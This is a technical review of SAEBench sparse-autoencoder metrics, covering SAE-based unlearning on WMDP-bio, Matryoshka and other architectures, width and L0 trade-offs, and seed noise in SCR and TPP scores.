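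| Setting | SAE A: WMDP-bio accuracy | SAE A: MMLU mistakes | SAE B: WMDP-bio accuracy | SAE B: MMLU mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 latents, clamped to −50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 latents, clamped to −100 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 20 latents, clamped to −100 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 |

SAE A removes more hazardous knowledge in every row, but its strongest setting fails the cut-off, so its score is 0.38. SAE B scores 0.50. Two fewer mistakes on history or geography would have raised A's score to 0.55. Such small differences can easily come from the choice of questions. Even a setting that causes mistakes on only 0.5% of all such questions would cause more than two mistakes in about one in five random samples of 300.

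Because SAEBench takes the best result of a sweep, a badly chosen clamping strength doesn't count against an SAE. However, it picks the best setting on the same questions it uses for the score, so the result is somewhat optimistic. Trying more settings can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so scores from different grids aren't comparable. The four strengths are also absolute numbers. If one SAE works best at 100 and another at 140, the grid tests the first at its best strength, but the nearest strengths it tests for the second are 100 and 200.

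A different way of weighing knowledge lost against damage done can reverse a ranking. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, compare an SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU retrains some of the model's weights so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. They calculate how much of its above-chance accuracy the model retains on each test, $R$, and combine the two:

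$$\text{alignment} = R_{\text{MMLU}} \times (1 - R_{\text{WMDP}})$$

Without filtering the questions, they found these accuracies:

| Method | WMDP-bio | MMLU subjects | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 | 0.807 |
| SAE method ("refusal clamp") | 0.272 | 0.535 | 0.823 |

The SAE method scores higher than RMU on alignment because it removes more hazardous knowledge. But it keeps only about 94% of the original MMLU accuracy, so a rule like SAEBench's would exclude this setting and leave RMU ahead.

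### What Farrell and colleagues found

Farrell and colleagues began the original clamping experiments with one latent in the middle of Gemma-2B that fires on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. They tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The right answer, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure, and the latent fires mainly on the words of that answer.

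With the latent clamped to 0, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. The probability of A began to fall when the clamp was between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on the MMLU questions didn't drop until the clamp went beyond −30. When the team tried other latents that fire on the same question, some had no effect and others did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only latents related to biology changed the answer with few side effects.

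The clamped model didn't change its answer consistently, though, and got the question wrong in 19 of 24 orders of the options. Across other latents and questions, this number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues point out that a model might lose a fact and start guessing, or might consistently give a new wrong answer, but they leave open which is preferable. SAEBench's accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

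For the main comparison, the team clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents of a 16k Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B and ran RMU with a range of settings. Both methods could lower WMDP-bio accuracy by similar amounts. Clamping hurt MMLU performance more, while RMU raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text more. The team concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a great deal before SAEs could compete with RMU.

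They also tested whether the decoder directions matter. A large push in any direction might disrupt the model, in which case an SAE would only need to detect biology text. They therefore used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but clamped randomly selected latents instead. This worked much worse on Gemma-2-2B, so the directions matter there, but it worked equally well on Gemma-2B. A high unlearning score may therefore sometimes come from the encoder's ability to detect a subject, which sparse probing already measures more directly.

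### How much depends on the intervention

Muhamed and colleagues showed that the intervention was a large part of the problem. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), ranks latents by their squared activation instead of by how often they fire. It then computes the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens with at least one chosen latent active}}{\text{all tokens in the prompt}}$$

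If $\rho$ is higher than for 95% of the retain texts, DSG clamps the chosen latents at every token, including tokens where they were off. Otherwise it clamps nothing. A single mention of a virus in a history question will therefore usually not trigger clamping, whereas Farrell's method would clamp any chosen latent that fired on it.

The team used SAEBench's question filter and reported each method's lowest WMDP-bio accuracy with at least 99% of MMLU accuracy intact:

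| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell's clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

These results correspond to SAEBench scores of about 0.41, 0.50 and 0.70. DSG brings accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. In a separate test with the same kind of SAE, unconditional clamping at strengths above 100 also removed the hazardous knowledge, but it lowered MMLU accuracy, while DSG kept it above 99%. The latents evidently allow much better unlearning than the standard procedure achieves. SAEBench uses the same procedure for every SAE, so their scores can still be compared, but a low score is weak evidence of how an SAE would perform with a better method.

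None of the four MMLU subjects used to test for side effects is biology, so an intervention that removed all knowledge of biology, harmless or not, could still pass the cut-off. Muhamed and colleagues came close to trying this with DSG when they selected 20 latents by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology", without using any forget or retain text. The best versions still outperformed both RMU and Farrell's clamping. The score therefore measures whether latents can separate biology from history and computer science, which is much easier than separating dangerous biology from the rest of the field.

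### Late layers, similar architectures and one test set

An SAE's layer sometimes affects its unlearning score more than its width does. Karvonen and colleagues scored Gemma Scope SAEs at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Unlearning worked best at the earlier layers. At the last layer tested in each model (19 and 31, respectively), scores were close to zero at every width. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with Farrell and colleagues, who used layer 3 for their main results but didn't compare layers.

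A likely reason is that by layer 19 the model has already used its knowledge of biology to choose an answer, much as ablation stops working on the first-letter task in late layers. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so clamping a latent to a fixed value may have a relatively smaller effect late in the model. In either case, a score near zero doesn't mean the latents at that layer are bad. SAEBench's own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B are at layer 12, later than the layers where Farrell, Khoriaty and Muhamed got their results.

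This may be partly why the metric barely separates architectures. ReLU SAEs, which do worse than all the others on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, are comparable to them on unlearning. With 522 questions and an accuracy of 0.6, the score also has a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of questions alone. The 2026 audit of SAEBench's reliability left this metric out, so it doesn't help establish how large a difference is meaningful.

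More test sets would help, but Karvonen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B performs well enough on only one of the existing ones. Muhamed counts only 275 questions that the model reliably answers, out of 1,987 in the part of WMDP on cyberattacks. Larger models would make more subjects usable.

WMDP-bio is also flawed because a model can answer some of its questions from the options alone. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually right. Gemma-2B answered 172 questions correctly in every order of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them when the team deleted the question and showed only the options. The filter removes inconsistent guesses, but it can't remove questions that a model consistently answers correctly by using patterns in the options. Some of the measured "unlearning"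 could therefore be a loss of the ability to use these patterns.

### Suppression without removal

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone. Clamping changes the model's activations but not its weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge. Their best method uses the biology latents only as a trigger for clamping a single latent associated with refusing requests. This can lower WMDP-bio accuracy without removing anything the model knows about biology.

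Muhamed and colleagues trained models on the WMDP-bio questions themselves to test how easily the knowledge returns. Accuracy recovered quickly after RMU, even though RMU changes the weights. When they trained the base model this way and then applied DSG, accuracy still rose, but more slowly. They say DSG does not guarantee complete removal.

Large clamps may also produce activations that never occur in the model's normal use. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this problem in image generators, where existing SAE methods caused visible faults in the images. A language model could similarly produce garbled text about biology, which would be scored as successful unlearning on a multiple-choice test.

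Other researchers use SAEs to guide changes to the model's weights instead. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses latents to define which directions the training should affect, and reports accuracy on the cyberattack questions 3.22% lower than the strongest competing method's. This approach leaves no clamp to switch off, but SAEBench's unlearning score doesn't cover it because the test only clamps latents.

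## What SAEBench found when it compared architectures

Karvonen and colleagues found that the variants aimed mainly at better reconstruction (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-annealing SAEs) were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly worse but led on most tests of the latents.

### The main comparison

The main comparison uses the 65k SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, because the architectures differ most clearly at that width. Karvonen and colleagues published the results mainly as charts, so this table gives positions instead of scores. The last three columns cover results at L0 values from 40 to 200, except where noted.

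| Architecture | Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Absorption | SCR, TPP and RAVEL | Sparse probing, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 5th | Best | Best | Best or near best |
| BatchTopK | 1st | In between | In between | Below Matryoshka |
| TopK | 2nd | In between | In between | Hard to separate |
| JumpReLU | 3rd | In between | In between | Hard to separate |
| Gated | 4th | In between, behind p-annealing | In between | Hard to separate |
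| P-annealing | 6th | In between, ahead of Gated | In between | Hard to separate |
| ReLU | 7th | Worst | Worst | Best of all at L0 above 200 |

The ranking of architectures by loss recovered holds only at low L0. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most architectures do about equally well, and only p-annealing and ReLU SAEs recover less. The ranking is also a poor guide to the quality of the latents, since Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but have more absorption.

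The architectures differ less on the remaining two metrics. On automated interpretability, Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs comparable to BatchTopK SAEs and better than many of the others. On unlearning, even ReLU SAEs perform about as well as the other architectures.

One of Matryoshka's five wins out of eight, sparse probing, is doubtful. The SAEBench paper counts it as a win, but Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka SAEs only "near best" on it in their online summary of March 2025. They also warn that the gains may shrink or disappear at smaller widths, and the lead on SCR does not appear on Pythia-160M.

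ReLU SAEs come last on five metrics. They come first only on sparse probing at k = 1, and only with an L0 above 200. The sparse probing score doesn't take sparsity into account. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs' advantage over PCA, which isn't sparse at all, is much smaller at k = 1 than at k = 5. Perhaps units that are often active do relatively well when a probe can use only one of them.

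### How large the lead is

Bussmann and colleagues give figures for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, leaving 30% of the variance unexplained instead of 28%, which is about 7% more error. At a higher L0, the model also predicts text about as well with Matryoshka reconstructions as with the others. The difference in absorption is much larger. SAEBench reports one minus absorption, so Matryoshka SAEs would score 0.95 against 0.51.

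Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. They don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative difference, but either would be large compared with the gap of about 0.03 that Chanin considers reliable for single runs of SCR at N = 10.

SAEBench and the paper by Bussmann and colleagues are not independent evidence. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, and Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with SAEBench's baselines, using its evaluations and training settings. The papers' agreement therefore doesn't show that the same lead would appear with another team, layer or training recipe.

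Training with five nested sets also took about 50% longer than ordinary training. SAEBench matches architectures by number of training tokens rather than computing time. In the same time, a BatchTopK SAE could train on about 50% more tokens. This probably wouldn't close the gap in absorption, because many of the scores improve only slowly after the first 50 million tokens.

### Why nesting could protect general latents

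The proposed explanation is that nested training removes the reward for absorption. Suppose the word "short" from the earlier example has activation $f_1 + f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "short". Suppose also that the smaller of two nested sets contains the "starts with S" latent, and only the full SAE contains the "short" latent.

With absorption, the S latent stays off and the "short" latent supplies both directions. The full SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the small set contributes nothing:

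$$\|f_1 + f_2\|^2 + 0 = 2$$

Without absorption, both latents fire. The full SAE is again perfect, and the small set now misses only $f_2$:

$$\|f_2\|^2 + 0 = 1$$

Absorption therefore doubles the total error on this word. In an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, neither arrangement produces error, and absorption frees an active latent for use elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to splitting. A small set has too few latents for each kind of punctuation mark to have its own, so one general punctuation latent reduces the set's error more than a narrower one would. The larger sets can still contain the narrower latents.

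Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each child feature occurs only when its more general parent does. The latent for a parent feature stopped firing in an ordinary SAE when one of the parent's children was present, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE. Each of the Matryoshka SAE's latents also had a direction that closely matched one true feature.

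In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on those two names because each had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents and still kept the general one intact. This is a single example, chosen because it shows the effect clearly.

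### Weakening the nesting

More systematic evidence comes from 65k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which the same team trained on 200 million tokens while changing one part of the method at a time:

| Change to the standard method | Reconstruction | Absorption | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on the errors of small sets | Better | Worse | SCR worse |
| Three nested sets instead of five | Better | Worse | SCR worse |
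| Ten nested sets instead of five | Worse | Slightly better | Automated interpretability worse |
| Larger sets can't influence how smaller ones learn | Worse | Better at low L0 | SCR and sparse probing worse |

Here "reconstruction" means how well the model predicts text with the SAE in place. The first two changes weaken the nesting, and the results move towards those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which has only one set, as expected from the explanation. The effect of weighting also follows from the "short" example. With three nested sets and equal weights, the error of the smallest set counts for a third of the loss. If the weights follow the number of latents that each set adds, that error might count for only a quarter, so absorption adds less to the loss.

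The exact sizes of the sets seem to matter less. In 16k SAEs, drawing the sizes at random for every batch gave similar results to fixed sizes, with slightly lower scores on SCR and sparse probing.

The last row of the table complicates the explanation of Matryoshka's lead on the other metrics. In standard training, errors in the larger reconstructions also adjust the latents in the smaller sets. Blocking this influence reduced absorption at a low L0 but worsened SCR and sparse probing scores, possibly because the changed method also reconstructed less well. Less absorption is therefore not enough to improve the SCR score.

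Matryoshka SAEs probably also lead on SCR and TPP because they split concepts less. If a BatchTopK SAE uses three latents for a concept that a Matryoshka SAE represents with one, ablating 20 latents will remove less of that concept. Bussmann and colleagues measured splitting only for first letters, though, so this explanation is a guess for gender and professions.

They also looked for signs that latents combine several concepts by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions, with about four active latents for each direction. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, the smaller SAE explained 55% of the variance among BatchTopK directions and 42% among Matryoshka directions. Matryoshka directions therefore seem to share fewer components. This test uses no labelled concepts, so it supports the claim of better disentanglement without relying on SAEBench's choice of professions and products.

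On the chess and Othello models from the earlier work on p-annealing, however, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage up to an L0 of 150 and did somewhat worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results at high L0 to the chess model's activations having only 512 dimensions. At low L0, the advantage may be missing because features such as "there is a knight on F3" don't form an obvious hierarchy, so there may be few general latents for nesting to protect.

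These experiments give good evidence that nesting reduces absorption. They give weaker evidence that this reduction causes the lead on SCR, TPP and RAVEL, because none of the changes affected absorption alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same useful latents in every training run or at every L0.

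### What happens as SAEs get wider

A wider SAE has room for more concepts, so one might expect every score to rise with width. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents and found that only some scores do:

| Metric | Most architectures | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Improves | Improves |
| Absorption | Worsens | Worsens slightly |
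| SCR with a fixed N | Worsens | Generally improves |

These trends use averages over L0 values from 40 to 200. The architectures have different L0 values within that range, so the averages are suitable for comparing widths but not architectures.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the decline. A wider SAE can replace one latent for a profession with several narrower ones, each of which may be easy to describe. That would explain why individual latents can become more interpretable while all the latents for a concept become harder to find. It would also explain why Matryoshka SAEs, which keep general latents in their small sets, don't show this decline.

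#### Does a fixed N penalise wide SAEs?

SCR deletes the same number of latents at every width. With N = 20, it deletes 0.12% of the latents in a 16k SAE and 0.03% in a 65k SAE, so the wider SAE might score lower simply because SCR deletes a smaller share of its latents.

To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared 16k and 65k SAEs at every N from 5 to 500. They report that architectures without nesting still did worse at the larger width, and conclude that the choice of N does not explain the decline. But according to the caption of the results chart, both ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs improved. ReLU SAEs have no nesting, so this contradicts the claim in the text that Matryoshka is the only architecture whose disentanglement improves with width. ReLU SAEs started with the lowest SCR scores, which may have left them more room to improve.

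Varying N also doesn't fully answer the objection, because at any given N the test still touches a smaller share of the wider SAE. The averages that Chanin measured for two Gemma Scope SAEs make it possible to compare equal shares as well:

| Latents ablated | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number (20 in each) | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Same share (5 in the 16k SAE, 20 in the 65k SAE) | 0.215 | 0.263 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

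The narrower SAE does better when the same number of latents is ablated in each SAE, and the wider one does better when the same share is ablated. This is consistent with splitting, because if every latent in the 16k SAE had split into four, removing the same concept would require ablating four times as many latents. The objection and the splitting explanation may therefore be much the same.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. The wider SAE is worse for a person who inspects latents one at a time, because the number of latents matters. That number may not matter for a program that can ablate hundreds of them. But even when each SAE uses its best N, the narrower one scores slightly higher on SCR (0.41 to 0.36), so ablating more latents doesn't quite close the gap.

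Training may also be a cause, since the average latent in a wider SAE had fewer examples to learn from. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the wider SAEs for longer to test this.

#### Gemma Scope up to a million latents

Karvonen and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger widths by scoring Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from 16k to 1 million at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability again improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Sparse probing scores were higher at later layers.

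The trade-off therefore continues over a 64-fold increase in width and isn't specific to one layer or to SAEBench's own training runs. All of these SAEs use JumpReLU without nesting, so the results confirm the problem that Matryoshka SAEs are supposed to solve but don't show that nesting solves it at a million latents.

### Which L0 is best

SAEs score better on RAVEL and TPP when their L0 is above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE with few active latents has to combine concepts. If it can use only one latent for a red triangle, it has to learn a latent for "red triangle", and ablating that latent removes both the colour and the shape. With two active latents, it can represent the colour and the shape separately.

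This can't be the whole explanation, because combined concepts should also lower SCR scores, and SCR doesn't favour such a high L0. Better reconstruction may explain part of the rise on RAVEL, but not on TPP, which adds the reconstruction error back.

The best architecture also depends on L0. Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead when L0 is above 200. Absorbing a general concept lets an ordinary SAE use one fewer active latent, which matters less when many are active, so nesting probably has less absorption to prevent. Someone who wants only the highest RAVEL or TPP score might choose an L0 above 400 and gain little from nesting, but would then have to read hundreds of active latents for every token.

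The recommended compromise, an L0 of 50–150, falls within the range where Matryoshka SAEs do best. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a large Matryoshka SAE with such an L0 may perform well across many tasks. The recommendation is a judgement from the charts, not a calculated result.

### Nesting in Gemma Scope 2

Google used nested training for its next public collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, SAE widths go up to 1 million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives reduced absorption as a reason for using a version of the Matryoshka loss, and Google DeepMind (2025) says the technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

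These SAEs are not the same as the ones SAEBench tested. They combine nesting with JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK, and use a different penalty to control L0:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\left(L_0 - L_0^{\text{target}}\right)^2$$

This penalty is zero at the target L0 and grows as L0 moves above or below it. With a target of 50, an L0 of 60 gives a penalty of $4\lambda$ and an L0 of 70 gives $16\lambda$. Unlike the original JumpReLU penalty, it lets researchers aim for a chosen L0. A second penalty discourages latents that fire very often. SAEBench's results make it plausible that nesting helps here too, but Google's decision to use nesting is not further evidence for this.

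The nested order of latents is also useful for training models that cover several layers at once, which take a lot of compute to train from scratch. McDougall and colleagues initialize these models with the first latents from each single-layer SAE, skipping those that duplicate a latent from an earlier layer.

Google's advice on L0 overlaps only slightly with SAEBench's. On the model page for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google recommends SAEs with a target L0 of 30–60 and widths of 64k or 256k for most tasks, but adds that the best choice may depend on the use.

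### Matching pursuit and other new methods

Matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but score poorly on SAEBench, the opposite of Matryoshka SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced them as a way to find features that form a hierarchy. They choose latents one at a time, without a separate encoder. At each step, the SAE picks the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

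An invented example shows why this reconstructs well. Suppose the activation is $x = (4, 3)$, the latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and two latents can be active. Their dot products with $x$ are 4, 3 and 4.8, so the third latent is chosen first. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) from $x$ leaves (1.12, −0.84). The first latent best matches this remainder, with a dot product of 1.12. Adding it gives a reconstruction of (4, 3.84), with a squared error of about 0.7.

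A TopK SAE that used the same directions as its encoder weights, with no biases, would choose the same two latents. But it would keep their original values, 4.8 and 4, which would count their overlap twice. Its reconstruction would be (6.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 9. Training would reduce this error, but a TopK SAE still can't take the first choice into account when it makes the second.

The example also shows how a good reconstruction can mislead. Suppose the true features are the first two directions, with strengths of 4 and 3, which would reproduce $x$ exactly. Matching pursuit instead starts with the third latent, because it resembles the sum of the two features, and never uses the second latent.

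In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) summarise earlier tests by Chanin in which matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations unusually well but scored poorly on SAEBench. They found a similar mismatch between reconstruction and latent quality on synthetic data, where Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. A more powerful way of choosing latents can therefore improve the sparsity-fidelity curve without finding better features, as with the infinitely wide SAE in the argument against that curve.

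A fixed N can also lower the scores of methods that duplicate latents. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests combinations of SAEs. The simplest method, naive bagging, combines SAEs trained from different random weights and scores poorly on both SCR and TPP. A likely reason is that each SAE has its own version of the same latent. If eight SAEs each have a latent for "she", ablating one of them removes only about an eighth of their combined contribution. The low score then reflects duplication, which is a drawback for a person reading the latents but doesn't mean that any one latent mixes concepts.

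Some newer methods report gains on only one version of a metric or one model. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces MF-SAEs, which, with 16k latents, beat the available baselines on SAEBench's standard sparse probing, which covers 35 tasks, at both layers and both L0 values tested. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, they improved on the baselines only marginally. The comparison with Gemma Scope is approximate because the L0 values don't match exactly.

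*Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR to test a change to SAE training. At a width of 65k on Pythia-160M, the new method scores higher than standard training at every L0. Matryoshka's lead on SCR doesn't appear on this model, so the result is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a larger one.

Papers also differ in which scores they report. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), which rescales activations before training, reports loss recovered, explained variance, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. *AbsTopK* leaves out automated interpretability because other researchers have questioned its reliability. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports results for sae-probes and RAVEL.

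Researchers can have good reasons to report only some metrics. The whitening paper, for instance, includes only scores that its researchers consider robust for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. But readers can't rank a method tested on SCR against one tested on RAVEL, and selective reporting can hide a method's weaknesses or strengths. If Bussmann and colleagues had reported only reconstruction, Matryoshka SAEs would have looked worse than earlier SAEs.

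## How random seeds and evaluation settings change the ranking

SAEBench's comparison of architectures gives one score per SAE and metric, which leaves open how much the scores would change if someone repeated the work. Chanin measures this in his audit of May 2026. He judges each score by five criteria:

1. It tracks the true quality of an SAE wherever the truth is known.
2. It improves as an SAE trains.
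3. It stays nearly the same when the evaluation runs again with another random seed.
4. It differs between SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
5. It ranks SAEs in the same order under settings that should be interchangeable.

The audit covers sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL, with reconstruction measures as a reference. It omits unlearning, which needs instruction-tuned models, and absorption, which measures one fault instead of overall quality. Matryoshka SAEs have their largest lead on absorption, so the audit doesn't test that lead.

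Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, based on evidence from synthetic data and from SAEs trained on real models. The evidence from real models is more mixed than the recommendation suggests. Chanin's audit is in the 2026 programme of ICML, which published SAEBench a year earlier, and nobody seems to have published a reply. In early May 2026, shortly before the audit, SAEBench's PyPI page listed SCR and TPP alongside sae-probes.

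### Five evaluations of the same SAE

SAEBench is designed to give the same scores every time it runs. This hides how much the scores depend on random choices, such as which texts the probes train on. To measure this reseed noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, changing the seed each time and not reusing stored activations. The SAE stayed the same, so all of the spread in scores comes from the evaluation.

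The last column below shows the difference between this SAE's average and the average of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, as an example of a difference someone might want to detect.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference | Difference from 16k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.000 |
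| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 0.031 | 0.100 |
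| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 36% | 0.063 | 0.024 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 | 0.055 |

Reseed noise is not a good reason to reject SCR at small N. Its standard deviation is a much larger percentage of the score than sparse probing's because the two scales start at different points. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5 in sparse probing, so only the remaining 0.222 of its score at k = 1 reflects what the probe has learned. The standard deviation is 4.1% of that remainder, almost the same as SCR's 4.4% at N = 10. In absolute terms, SCR is slightly less noisy than sparse probing at k = 1, and the two Gemma Scope SAEs differ by more than three times the smallest reliable difference.

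There is good reason to distrust TPP. At N = 10, its smallest reliable difference (0.039) is larger than the SAE's score (0.025), so a single run couldn't reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero.

The noise also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the test on the 16k Gemma Scope SAE and on one SAE each for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. He estimates that the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two, but his tables contain larger differences. For TPP at N = 10, the standard deviation is 0.003 on GPT-2 Small and 0.015 on the 16k Gemma SAE. For SCR at N = 500, it is 0.007 on Llama and 0.060 on GPT-2 Small. The thresholds in the table are a rough guide for other SAEs, and he advises recalculating them when a decision is close.

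### How large a difference has to be

The threshold comes from a standard test. Suppose we evaluate two equally good SAEs once each. If a single score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variances of the two scores add, so their difference has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is known, 95% of such differences would be smaller than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$.

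But $\sigma$ isn't known. The estimate $s$ comes from only five runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. The test allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of runs):

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR at N = 10, this gives a threshold of 3.93 × 0.008 = 0.031. A difference between SAE scores of 0.20 and 0.22 could therefore easily be noise, while a difference between 0.20 and 0.25 would be convincing.

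Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ seeds for each SAE, Chanin gives the formula

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2} \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the value for $2S - 2$ degrees of freedom. Three seeds give 2.776 × 0.816 ≈ 2.3, and five give 2.306 × 0.632 ≈ 1.5. He states these multipliers as 1.6 and 1.0, which is what the formula gives if the 2 under the square root is left out. Anyone who used his numbers would accept differences that are too small. The correct thresholds for SCR at N = 10 are about 0.018 with three seeds and 0.012 with five.

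Running extra seeds takes time because each one needs new activations and new probes. Based on timings from Karvonen and colleagues, one SCR evaluation of a 16k SAE takes 28 minutes including setup, so five take 140 minutes.

The threshold may be too strict when two SAEs are evaluated with the same seed, which is SAEBench's default. Both SAEs are then tested with the same texts and probes. If an unusually easy set of texts raises both scores, the difference between them changes less than with independent seeds. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.5, for example, the threshold for SCR at N = 10 would fall from 0.031 to 0.022. The audit doesn't report this correlation.

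The threshold can also be too lenient, because it applies to one comparison at a time. Seven architectures form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, about one pair on average would still exceed a 95% threshold by chance.

### Scores that fall during training

For SCR and TPP, the choice of N can matter more than the seed. SAEBench's main results use N = 20, while the audit treats N = 10 as standard. To test whether the scores improve with training, Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka at each of two L0 values, 50 and 100. Each had 32,768 latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as SAEBench's own SAEs. He scored 28 snapshots of each.

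He then fitted a straight line to each score from 100 million tokens onwards. The table shows the slopes, in points of score per billion tokens:

| N | TPP, lowest to highest of the four SAEs | SCR, BatchTopK with L0 of 50 | SCR, BatchTopK with L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.016 to +0.039 | −0.040 | −0.019 |
| 5 | +0.025 to +0.057 | −0.028 | −0.030 |
| 10 | +0.010 to +0.039 | −0.065 | −0.033 |
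| 20 | −0.017 to +0.014 | −0.065 | −0.070 |
| 50 | −0.048 to −0.021 | −0.077 | −0.066 |
| 100 | −0.056 to −0.028 | −0.083 | −0.103 |
| 500 | −0.062 to −0.026 | −0.038 | −0.060 |

During training, TPP rises for all four SAEs at N = 10 and falls for all four from N = 50 upwards. At SAEBench's N of 20, TPP hardly changes, and the direction of the change differs between SAEs. The audit's introduction states without qualification that TPP gets worse as an SAE trains, but this is not true at the N that the audit treats as standard.

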